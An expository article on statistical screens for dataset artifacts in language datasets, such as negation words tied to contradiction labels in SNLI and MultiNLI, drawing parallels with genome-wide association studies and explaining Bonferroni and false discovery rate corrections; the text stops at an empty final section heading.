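# Multiple testing and confounding in automated searches for dataset artifacts

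## Dataset artifacts, association screens and genome-wide scans

A dataset artifact is an association that comes from the way people or programs made the data, not from the task the data should represent. In one widely used collection of sentence pairs for training language models, the word "nobody" appeared almost exclusively with the label "contradiction", because the people who wrote the sentences had found it an easy way to contradict things. Researchers look for artifacts with screens, which test many features for association with a label or with each other, without choosing suspected artifacts beforehand. A feature is any property of an example that a program can compute, such as whether it contains a certain word or exceeds a certain length. Human geneticists run similar searches over the genome, and they learned from hard experience how many false findings such searches can produce.

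### Negation in natural language inference

In natural language inference, a system reads one sentence, the premise, and labels a second, the hypothesis, as an entailment (true if the premise is true), a contradiction (false if the premise is true) or neutral (it could be either). Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets of the 2010s, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and its successor MultiNLI. Each worker saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses, each to fit a label set in advance: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.

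Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, argued that workers took shortcuts. They often made the premise vaguer for an entailment, such as by turning a dog into an animal, added a purpose or cause for a neutral sentence, and negated something for a contradiction. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for any of them. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently gave a similar explanation. The premises in SNLI were captions of Flickr photographs, and most captions describe somebody doing something, so a worker could contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person was asleep or that nobody was there. Nothing in the task rewarded a subtler contradiction. The word "cat" was also associated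 with contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs.

Both groups tested for artifacts by hiding the premise. A label that depends on two sentences should be hard to predict from one of them, yet Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple word-counting classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 67% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34% for a baseline that always guessed the most common label. On MultiNLI, the classifier scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%. Poliak and colleagues tried a small neural network on ten inference datasets and beat the same kind of baseline on six. These results describe the datasets of that time, but the pattern was not limited to data written by crowdworkers. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) found related artifacts, including negation, in clinical inference data that physicians had annotated.

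### One association in a 2×2 table

One can measure the association between a feature and a label by counting examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) marked each hypothesis in their MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs by whether it contained one of four negation words ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of pairs for each combination of label and negation. Merging the entailment and neutral rows leaves four counts.

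| | Negation word present | No negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| Entailment or neutral | 3,513 | 134,006 |

Contradictions make up 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word and 30% of those without one. The odds ratio expresses this comparison as a single number, the odds of a label when a feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The odds of contradiction are 11,158 to 3,513 with a negation word, or about 3.18 to 1, and 57,498 to 134,006 without one, or about 0.43 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore about 7.4. A value of 1 would mean no association, and a value below 1 would mean that contradiction was less likely with a negation word than without one.

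An odds ratio measures how strong an association is in the data, but not whether chance could have produced it. To test that, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the statement a test tries to reject, which is usually that the feature has no association with the label. If negation had no association with the label, about 4,885 of the 14,671 hypotheses with a negation word would be contradictions, the same rate as in the whole dataset. The table has 11,158. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from expectation if the null hypothesis is true. Randomly shuffling the labels would typically move the count by about 55 in either direction. The observed count is more than 6,200 above expectation, so the p-value has more than 2,800 zeros after the decimal point.

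The p-value depends on both the strength of the association and the amount of data. A dataset one thousandth the size, with the same proportions, would have the same odds ratio of 7.4 but a p-value of roughly 0.0003. In a very large dataset, a feature with an odds ratio barely above 1 can have a tiny p-value.

### Testing every word

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues scored every word against every label by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated. They then read the top of each list, so they didn't have to guess beforehand that negation would matter, and neither did the other 2018 group. This kind of search is a feature-label screen, in which the label stays fixed and the program goes through the features. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) ran a larger screen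 with a formal test of whether the labels for each of the 28,000 words in the SNLI vocabulary departed from an even three-way split. The title refers to a theory about which of these departures count as artifacts. Besides the known words, the test picked out very common words that lean slightly towards one label, such as "for" and "to" towards neutral. A ranking by strength alone puts these words far down the list.

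A small p-value means something different when it comes from one of many tests. By convention, a researcher with one hypothesis calls a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is nothing to find. Suppose no word in SNLI were associated with any label, and someone ran one test at that level for each of the 28,000 words. On average, 28,000 × 0.05 = 1,400 words would pass. This average holds even if the words are not independent, although dependence makes the actual number vary more. A reader could no doubt find plausible explanations for many of these "significant" words.

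Two words from the SNLI counts of Poliak and colleagues illustrate the effect of testing many words. "Opposing" occurred five times, always in an entailment. If a third of all hypotheses are entailments and the word is irrelevant, the probability of this is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. That would be impressive for a word that someone had suspected beforehand, but among 28,000 irrelevant words with five uses each, about 115 would show the same pattern. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. The corresponding probability is (1/3)⁵², about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵, which is too small for chance to be a plausible explanation in a vocabulary of any realistic size.

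The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting at least one false finding, at or below the chosen level. Gardner and colleagues used a starting level of 0.01 instead of 0.05, so a word needed a p-value of about 0.00000036 or less. Less strict procedures control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

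### Features against features

Some datasets have no labels, and some artifacts are unrelated to labels. A feature-feature screen searches all pairs of features for those that occur together more often than expected. It can reveal, for example, that all the French texts in a training set contain emojis. Single words work poorly as features because one concept can be worded in many ways, so recent screens often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

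A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that translates the internal state of a language model into a long list of recognisable concepts. When a language model reads a text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers, each of which usually mixes many concepts. The autoencoder converts that list, x, into a longer list, a, and then tries to rebuild x from a. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which training minimises ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises many or large entries in a, and a larger λ drives more of them to zero. As a result, each entry, called a latent, tends to switch on for only one concept. Training does not specify which concepts to learn, so the latents have to be named afterwards. Jiang, Sun and colleagues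 (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave a language model ten phrases that activated a latent and ten that did not, and asked it to describe what the first ten had in common; the answer might be "mentions of dogs". To label a whole document, they took each latent's highest value over all the tokens and reduced it to present or absent. One pass through the text therefore gives tens of thousands of yes-or-no features.

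Jiang and colleagues used these features to search for pairs of latents that occurred together unusually often but had largely unrelated descriptions. The second condition excluded obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". In a set of internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. This kind of search involves far more comparisons than testing a word list. Their autoencoder came with descriptions for 61,521 latents, which form about 1.9 billion pairs. Testing every pair at the 0.05 level would produce about 95 million false positives if no two latents were associated.

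People call both feature-label and feature-feature screens unsupervised because neither requires a researcher to name candidate concepts in advance. Peng and colleagues make this distinction by whether a concept is an input or an output of the analysis. Testing whether negation predicts contradiction takes negation as an input, whereas a search for whatever predicts contradiction can return negation as an output. In machine learning, however, "unsupervised" usually means learning without labels, and a feature-label screen uses labels. A feature-feature screen on SAE latents is unsupervised in this sense too, since neither the search nor the training of the autoencoder needs labels.

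### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, tests many genetic variants individually for association with a trait. The usual variant is a position in the DNA where people commonly differ by a single letter. Bush and Moore (2012) describe the procedure in *Chapter 11*, a textbook introduction. Researchers first choose a trait, which may be a quantity such as cholesterol level or a yes-or-no diagnosis such as multiple sclerosis, and fix rules for measuring it. They then use a DNA chip to read between 500,000 and a million variants from each participant. The variant that affects the trait need not be among them, because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together and a nearby variant can stand in for it. A hit therefore marks a region of the genome and does not by itself identify a cause.

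The researchers then test each variant separately. For a diagnosis, they use either a test on a table of counts like the one above or a logistic regression, which also gives an odds ratio. The regression can adjust for other characteristics of the participants, including ancestry, which would otherwise produce misleading associations. Finally, the researchers keep the variants whose p-values fall below a very strict threshold and try to replicate the associations in an independent sample. The samples have to be large because most variants that GWAS has found for common diseases raise the risk by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.

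The standard significance threshold for genome-wide scans is 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* traces it to a proposal by Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas. It is a Bonferroni correction, 0.05 divided by 1,000,000 independent tests. The million reflects common variation across the whole genome, not the number of variants on a particular chip. Because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, several million tests may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent tests.

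*Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) checked the figure on British genotypes using permutation. This method shuffles the trait among the participants so that any real association disappears, reruns the whole scan, and records the smallest p-value. Repeating this many times gives the threshold at which only 5% of scans produce a false finding. Dudbridge and Gusnanto did this for increasingly dense sets of variants and extrapolated to complete coverage, which gave a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, equivalent to about 700,000 independent tests. The threshold varies with the people in the study. In *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth*, 7.5 million variants amounted to about 432,000 independent tests, for a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Geneticists have mostly kept the round number, including in a recent scan,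 *A multi-ancestry genetic reference for the Quebec population*.

### The candidate-gene failures

Geneticists used to rely on candidate-gene studies, in which they picked a gene because its known biology made it a plausible influence on a disease, then tested it in a sample that was small by present standards. Depression is the best-documented case. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a literature search in 2013 returned more than 1,500 hits, covering tests of almost 200 genes, and few research groups agreed with each other. Pooling the published studies did not resolve the disagreement. The results looked rather encouraging, though, because seven of the 26 genes with pooled results had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two.

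*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) retested the 18 genes studied most often for depression, using preregistered analyses and samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. None showed a clear association with depression, and as a set they were no more strongly associated with it than other genes. The earlier findings were probably false positives. Each team had tested only a few hypotheses, but the field as a whole had tested many, at a significance threshold meant for a single test. Pooling the published results could not correct for this.

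*Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of the field, reports that a genomics panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended replacing candidate-gene studies of psychiatric and behavioural traits with large scans that don't preselect genes. The strict threshold and the second sample became standard in those scans. Most parts of such a scan have a counterpart in an artifact screen. One of these counterparts is the source of an example, which may be a website, hospital, annotator, generating model or collection round.

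| Genome-wide association study | Artifact screen |
|---|---|
| Participant | Example in the dataset |
| Genetic variant | Feature, such as a word or an SAE latent |
| Trait | Label, or the second feature of a pair |
| Ancestry | Source |
| Replication in an independent sample | Replication on held-out data |

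## What an artifact is and what a screen's null hypothesis says

A feature-label screen finds words that occur unusually often with one label, but not all of these words are artifacts. In film reviews, "amazing" tends to come with a positive label because people use it to praise films. In natural language inference, "not" tends to come with contradiction partly because crowdworkers took shortcuts. The strength of the association does not separate the two cases. In the automated screen that *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) ran on both kinds of data, the words that most people would consider legitimate evidence had the stronger association. Among IMDb reviews with "amazing", "astonishing" or "astonished", 83% were positive, an odds ratio of 5.25. Among MultiNLI hypotheses with a negation word, 53% were contradictions, an odds ratio of 2.86. The negation words included "not" and contractions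 such as "don't", which are less closely tied to contradiction than "nobody" or "never".

### Any association with a single word

Gardner and colleagues took the strictest view of what counts as an artifact. They argued that no single feature should give any information about the label in a language understanding task. They called this a competency problem, in which p(y | x), the probability of label y given feature x, is the same for every label. With two labels, it is always a half. A competent reader does not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Under this definition, any departure from an even split is an artifact, and "amazing" and "not" are both artifacts.

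The argument depends on the purpose of the data. Gardner and colleagues accepted that a program for sorting real film reviews should use the word "amazing" as evidence. They were concerned about datasets that test whether a machine understands language, because a machine can do well on such a test by relying on single words, without understanding much.

An even split is a sensible standard only if the labels are equally common. A more general version compares a label's frequency among examples containing the word with its frequency in the whole dataset. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, used this version on about 5,000 commonsense statements. Experts had judged only 22% of the statements plausible, so under an even-split standard almost every common word would have counted as an artifact. Ravuru and Srivastava also define an artifact as a departure from the label's overall frequency.

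Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, objected that the argument also applies to phrases. If context can reverse the meaning of "amazing", it can also reverse the meaning of "very good". In their toy dataset of four texts, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset has no single-word artifacts. A model could still memorise the pairs, and it would then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would leave nothing to learn, because each text is only two words long. The same happens in any dataset after balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Gardner and colleagues conceded that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

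Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubted that perfect balance is desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model could not learn these assumptions from a perfectly balanced dataset.

### Associations absent from an ideal dataset

A different approach compares the dataset with the task it should represent. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, called a feature an artifact if it correlates with the label in the dataset, D, but not in an ideal distribution of examples, D\*. Sampling from D\* is usually impractical, so they suggested approximating it by imagining that well-trained experts label a careful random sample of the texts the model will eventually handle. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*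 (2024) has a similar category of "sampling-induced" correlations, which arise when people do not sample the world at random, for instance because they scrape websites carelessly.

If D\* consists of ordinary film reviews, "amazing" is not an artifact, since people use it as praise outside the dataset too. "Not" would be an artifact because, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

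This definition does not allow for degrees. Suppose negation had an odds ratio of 1.3 for contradiction in natural text, and crowdworkers' habits raised it to 7.4. The correlation would exist in both D and D\*, so negation would not count as an artifact, even though most of the association came from how people made the data. It is more useful to compare the size of the association in the two distributions and treat the excess as the artifact.

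Whether a feature counts as an artifact can also depend on the choice of D\*. Some IMDb reviews contain a score, such as 8/10. Pezeshkpour and colleagues treated these scores as an artifact, explaining that they took the task to be inferring sentiment from prose that does not state it explicitly. On that understanding, D\* consists of film reviews with the scores removed. But reviewers also write scores outside the dataset, and those scores presumably match their opinions, so someone who wants to sort real reviews could reasonably choose a D\* that includes them.

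### Features that do not affect the label

A causal definition depends on whether changing the feature would change the correct label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label. Eisenstein argued that the artifacts most worth removing are features like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though the label is invariant to them.

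Eisenstein used a small model of restaurant reviews to show how such a correlation can arise. In the model, (1 + α)/4 of the reviews praise pizza, (1 + α)/4 criticise sushi, (1 − α)/4 criticise pizza and (1 − α)/4 praise sushi. A pizza review is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.2, 60% of pizza reviews are positive, although the word "pizza" does not affect the sentiment of any of them. Among people who prefer sushi, α would be negative and the correlation would reverse. The correlation between "amazing" and praise is more robust, because it would reverse only if the word changed its meaning.

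A label can also depend on a word that has no correlation with it. Suppose each review contains a positive or negative adjective, with or without a negation. The adjective and the negation are both uncorrelated with sentiment only if exactly half of the positive reviews and exactly half of the negative ones contain a negation. "Wasn't disappointing" would have to be as common as "was delicious". Larger vocabularies add more such conditions, so Eisenstein concluded that a dataset in which no word correlates with the label would be "vanishingly rare".

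Deleting "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so the label is not invariant to the word, and the causal definition does not classify it as an artifact. But that definition doesn't account for crowdworkers using negation more than they needed to. Eisenstein acknowledged that neither correlation nor invariance gives a reason to treat negation differently from an adjective.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, handled this case by separating two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example that contains it would change the example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. For the sentiment of a review, both probabilities are near zero for the film title "Titanic".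 Negation is often necessary but seldom sufficient. Given a premise that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but a reader could not tell this without the word "not". Adding "not" to another hypothesis may not create a contradiction.

Joshi and colleagues also pointed out that a word can both affect the label and be favoured by annotators. This seems the best description of "not", because part of its association with the label belongs to the task and part is an artifact. The distinction matters for repairs, since a model should ignore "Titanic" but would misread many sentences if it ignored "not". When Joshi and colleagues removed information about such necessary features from a model's internal representations, its performance fell substantially.

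| Definition of an artifact | "Amazing" in film reviews | "Not" in inference data |
|---|---|---|
| Any association between a single feature and the label | Artifact | Artifact |
| An association that is absent from the ideal data | Not an artifact if the ideal data are ordinary reviews | Artifact if natural text lacks the association |
| An association with a feature that does not affect the label | Not an artifact | Not an artifact |

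Defining an artifact by how the data were made is closest to the comparison with ideal data. Under this definition, "amazing" is legitimate and the excess association of "not" is an artifact. In practice, machine-learning researchers are seldom this explicit. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition of a spurious correlation. The more common objections were that a correlation would not hold in new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or was not one that a human would use (18%). Bell and Wang concluded that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what the developer wanted the model to do, and rarely on the data alone.

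Geneticists can define their target more easily. They want variants that affect a trait, or that lie close to ones that do, and they try to discard associations due to ancestry. A researcher who screens for artifacts is often looking for the kind of association that a geneticist would discard, and both kinds look the same in a table of counts.

### How a slight bias becomes significant

A standard feature-label screen tests the null hypothesis that a feature has no association with the label. Rejecting this hypothesis establishes an artifact only under the definition of Gardner and colleagues. Under the other definitions, it identifies a candidate artifact, and the researcher still needs a sample from better data or some knowledge of what affects the label to confirm it.

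Gardner and colleagues used a simple model, rejection sampling, to study how bias in data collection leads to associations. In an example of this model, a person draws reviews from a population in which "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Whenever a negative review contains the word, the person discards it with probability r and draws another. They keep all other reviews. The resulting data resemble what annotators who preferred positive uses of "amazing" would produce, although real annotators don't work this way.

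Consider 200 draws that contain the word, 100 positive and 100 negative. The person keeps all 100 positive reviews and, on average, 100(1 − r) negative ones. The probability that a review with "amazing" is positive is therefore

p(y | x) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

Drawing replacements does not change this, because they go through the same filter. With no bias, r is 0 and the probability is 0.5. If the person discards every negative review with the word, r and the probability are both 1. If they discard one in ten, r is 0.1 and the probability is 1/1.9, or 0.526.

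More data will not remove the bias. The observed share of positive reviews, p̂, varies around p = 1/(2 − r) with variance p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of reviews that contain the word. As n grows, p̂ settles ever more closely around 0.526 instead of 0.5. The test measures the distance from the null value, p₀, in standard errors:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

With p₀ = 0.5 and p̂ at its expected value, this simplifies to z = r√n/(2 − r), which is √n/19 for r = 0.1. A Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words at a level of 0.01 requires a z of about 5, which the word reaches after 9,025 occurrences. A word with a weaker bias also reaches this threshold, but needs more occurrences.

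| Probability of discarding a negative review (r) | Share of positive reviews among those with the word | Occurrences needed for z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 225 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 9,025 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 990,025 |

For their SNLI screen, Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to 1/3. By the same formula, a word with 100 occurrences passes if about 57% of them carry one label, but a word with 100,000 occurrences needs only about 34.1%. This is why the screen picked out words as common as "for" and "to". For entailment, the word with the highest z was "there". (The formula treats every occurrence as independent, which repeated words are not, so it overstates the evidence somewhat.)

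Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artifacts when they ran the test on a random 24% of the SNLI training data. The crowdworkers and their habits were the same, but the smaller sample roughly halves every z, since √0.24 is about 0.49. A word with a z of 8 in the full data would have a z of about 4 in the sample and would no longer pass the threshold.

They also checked whether these words influenced models. They took a small language model trained on SNLI and gave it one word at a time, once as the premise with no hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with no premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average confidence in the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset with about a hundredth as much data, the difference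 for entailment was only 2.2 points. The experiment shows that words with a high z can sway a model, although one-word inputs are very unnatural. It is weaker evidence about faint associations, because a high z can come from a strong association in a rarer word or a faint one in a common word.

### Why exact null hypotheses are almost always false

The null hypothesis in these tests is exact, so it is false if the true share is 0.5001 instead of 0.5. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argued that such a hypothesis is never true of language, because people choose their words for a purpose. Kilgarriff's example was supermarket purchases. Cat food or shoe polish may sell better on Saturdays, in hot weather, or to richer people, and any such effect, however slight, would mean that purchases of the two are not independent, even though there is no obvious reason for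 them to be related. A thousand shopping trips would be too few to reveal this, but a billion would probably be enough.

Kilgarriff argued that the result of a significance test on a very large sample mainly reflects the sample's size. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, "the" occurs about six million times and "cat food" 66 times. Almost anything we test will have a significant association with "the" and an insignificant one with "cat food", regardless of how important either association is.

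Psychologists met the same problem earlier. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) used the term "crud factor" for the tendency of nearly everything in psychology to correlate at least slightly with nearly everything else. He described large datasets in which almost all pairs of variables had statistically significant correlations. A theory that predicts a correlation between two traits will therefore usually pass a significance test even if the theory is wrong. An artifact screen on a large dataset has a similar problem, because topic, style, length and source connect most features to most others, directly or indirectly.

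Corrections for multiple testing do not solve this problem, because they limit the number of findings due to chance, and crud consists of real associations that would appear again in a new sample. A stricter threshold only raises the amount of data needed to detect them. Dividing the significance level by another thousand raises the required z from about 5 to about 6.2, and a dataset one and a half times as large makes up the difference.

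The number of artifacts a screen reports is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's quality. Fang and colleagues applied the test to their commonsense statements, found artifacts in 83 of 3,852 words, and described this as relatively few. In a set of about 5,000 examples, however, most words are too rare for the test to flag a moderate association. By the formula above, a word with 100 occurrences would be flagged only if about 41% of them were in plausible statements, nearly double the overall rate of 22%. If the dataset were a hundred times larger with the same proportions, about 24% would be enough, and the screen would report many more artifacts from the same annotation process.

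Linguists have disagreed about what to do instead. Gries (2010), in the mailing-list reply *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, defended significance tests against Kilgarriff, citing evidence that p-values sometimes work exactly as intended once corrected for multiple testing. This is plausible for moderate samples, in which only fairly strong associations can pass. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, argued that linguists should abandon such tests because collections of naturally occurring text do not meet the assumptions for drawing conclusions about a language from a sample. Part of this objection is easy to accept for a fixed dataset, because the association in the dataset is a fact that needs no test. A test matters when someone wants to know whether further data from the same process would also show the association.

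### Testing against a minimum effect

A better null hypothesis is that the association is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a minimum odds ratio, m, and tests whether the true odds ratio is greater than m instead of whether it differs from 1. If a, b, c and d are the four counts in the 2×2 table and OR is the observed odds ratio, the test statistic is

z = (ln OR − ln m) / √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

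The denominator is the standard error of the log odds ratio. Setting m to 1 gives the ordinary test. To look for features that make a label less likely, one tests in the same way whether the odds ratio is below 1/m.

For the four negation words in MultiNLI, the odds ratio is 7.4. Its logarithm is 2.00, with a standard error of 0.020 calculated from the counts. Testing against a minimum odds ratio of 2, whose logarithm is 0.69, gives z = (2.00 − 0.69)/0.020, or about 65, so negation passes easily.

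The outcome is different for a word with the slight bias of r = 0.1. Reviews that contain it have odds of 100 to 90 of being positive, and the rest are evenly divided, so the odds ratio is 1.11. With a million reviews that contain the word and a million that don't, the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.0028. The ordinary test gives a z of about 37 and strongly rejects the null hypothesis. The test against a minimum odds ratio of 2 gives a z of about −208. More data would push this z further below zero, so the word would fail the second test however large the dataset became.

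Some screens use a minimum in a weaker way. Ravuru and Srivastava required a significant result in the ordinary test and, separately, an observed odds ratio above a minimum. This removes weak associations in common features, but an odds ratio observed in a few examples can be far too high by chance. Their highest reported odds ratio for MultiNLI, 10.01, was for pairs with a word such as "always" in the premise and one such as "never" in the hypothesis. The published rates and p-value are consistent with five contradictions among only six such pairs in the data they used for checking. If the true odds ratio were 2, about half of such pairs would be contradictions, and five or more out of six would occur 11% of the time. The data therefore do not rule out a true odds ratio of 2 or less.

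No statistical procedure can determine m. A round number such as 2 is convenient but arbitrary, and the odds ratio may not be the best scale, because it ignores how common a feature is. One alternative is to calculate how much the feature could improve a guesser's accuracy. Negation words appear in 7.1% of the MultiNLI pairs, and 76% of those pairs are contradictions. Someone who guessed labels at random, but always chose contradiction after seeing a negation word, would score about 3 percentage points higher than by guessing at random throughout. A benchmark's builders could decide to tolerate a gain of at most one point from any single feature and set the minimum accordingly.

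People who know what the data are for should choose the minimum association before they see the results. The minimum can differ between features in the same dataset. In data for training a toxic comment filter, a slight association between the name of a religion and the toxic label could do more harm than a strong one between exclamation marks and that label. For a word like "amazing", which has a legitimate association with the label, a sensible minimum is the odds ratio in ordinary reviews. The test then measures how much the construction of the dataset added to that association. This requires a sample of ordinary reviews for comparison, and the standard error must include that sample's uncertainty.

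## Controlling false discoveries over a fixed list of features

A screen gives each feature a p-value, from either a test of no association or a test against a minimum effect, and the analyst must then decide which features to report. This decision is simplest when the list of features is fixed before anyone looks at the labels, as with the vocabulary of SNLI or the latents of a published autoencoder. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the now-standard procedure under this assumption. A search that generates hypotheses as it runs requires other tools, such as e-values, which are measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

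### Two error rates

Let R be the number of features a screen reports and V the number of false findings among them. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, which counts as 0 if the screen reports nothing. If no feature is associated with the label, every finding is false, so V/R is always 0 or 1 and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is the same or lower. For example, if 5 of 100 findings are false, the screen has made a family-wise error, and V/R is 0.05.

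Benjamini and Hochberg recommended the false discovery rate for problems such as screening chemicals as potential drugs, where a second phase of research can eliminate false leads if there are not too many. Most artifact screens are similar, because somebody will look at the examples behind a finding before changing the data. The family-wise error rate makes more sense if a program automatically deletes examples for every flagged feature.

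A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over all the datasets that the same process could have produced, so the share of false findings in a particular list can differ from 5%. The note *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which all the null hypotheses are true and all the tests are identical. With a target of 5%, there are no findings in 95% of datasets, and in the other 5% every test gives a false finding. A hundred latents that respond to the same phrase would behave in much the same way.

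The average also applies only to the whole list. Suppose a screen reports 100 words at a false discovery rate of 5%, and 80 of them are well-known artifacts. If a researcher publishes only the 20 surprising ones, they will probably include most of the roughly five false findings, so the false share may be close to 25%. Findings that barely pass the threshold are also less reliable than the average. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) estimates that, in a comparison of gene activity in prostate cancer patients and healthy men, a gene at the edge of the list was about twice as likely to be a false finding as the average gene on it.

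### Three procedures on ten p-values

The table lists ten p-values in order of size, with the thresholds that three procedures set for them at a level of 0.05. Six are below 0.05, so a researcher who made no correction would report six features.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
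| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Features reported | | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold for every feature at 0.05/10 = 0.005, and three features pass. Each feature without an association has at most a 0.5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one such feature passes is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 5% for ten features. This bound holds however the tests depend on each other.

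The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses a threshold that rises with rank. If there are N tests and the target rate is q, the threshold for the i-th smallest p-value is iq/N. The researcher starts with the largest p-value and works up the table until one is at or below its threshold, then reports that feature and all those with smaller p-values. Here the sixth p-value, 0.041, is above its threshold of 0.030, but the fifth, 0.018, is below 0.025, so the procedure reports five features. A feature can be reported even if its p-value is above its own threshold. If the fourth and fifth p-values had been 0.022 and 0.024, the fourth would have been above its threshold of 0.020, but the procedure would still have reported both features because the fifth was below 0.025.

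Benjamini and Hochberg also described the procedure as a search for the largest p-value cut-off that keeps the share of false discoveries acceptable. If none of the N features had an association, about Nt of them would have p-values below a cut-off t. Dividing Nt by the number of features that pass gives a rough upper estimate of the share that are false discoveries. For a cut-off of 0.018, the estimate is 10 × 0.018/5, or 3.6%. For 0.041, it is 10 × 0.041/6, or 6.8%, which is too high. Benjamini and Hochberg tried the procedure on 15 comparisons from a trial of heart attack treatments. The Bonferroni correction supported three differences, and their procedure also supported a fourth, lower mortality (p = 0.0095).

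The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure works the same way but with a lower target, q divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, which reduces the target from 5% to 1.7%, and only three features pass. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that, with this lower target, the false discovery rate stays at or below q under any dependence between the tests.

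The sum grows slowly, from about 10.8 for the 28,000 words of SNLI to about 22 for 1.9 billion pairs of latents. For 28,000 words, the Benjamini-Yekutieli thresholds are higher than the Bonferroni threshold from the eleventh rank onwards, so if at least eleven words pass a Bonferroni correction, at least as many will pass the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. Neither method requires any assumption about dependence, but Benjamini-Yekutieli controls only the false discovery rate.

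### Dependence between features

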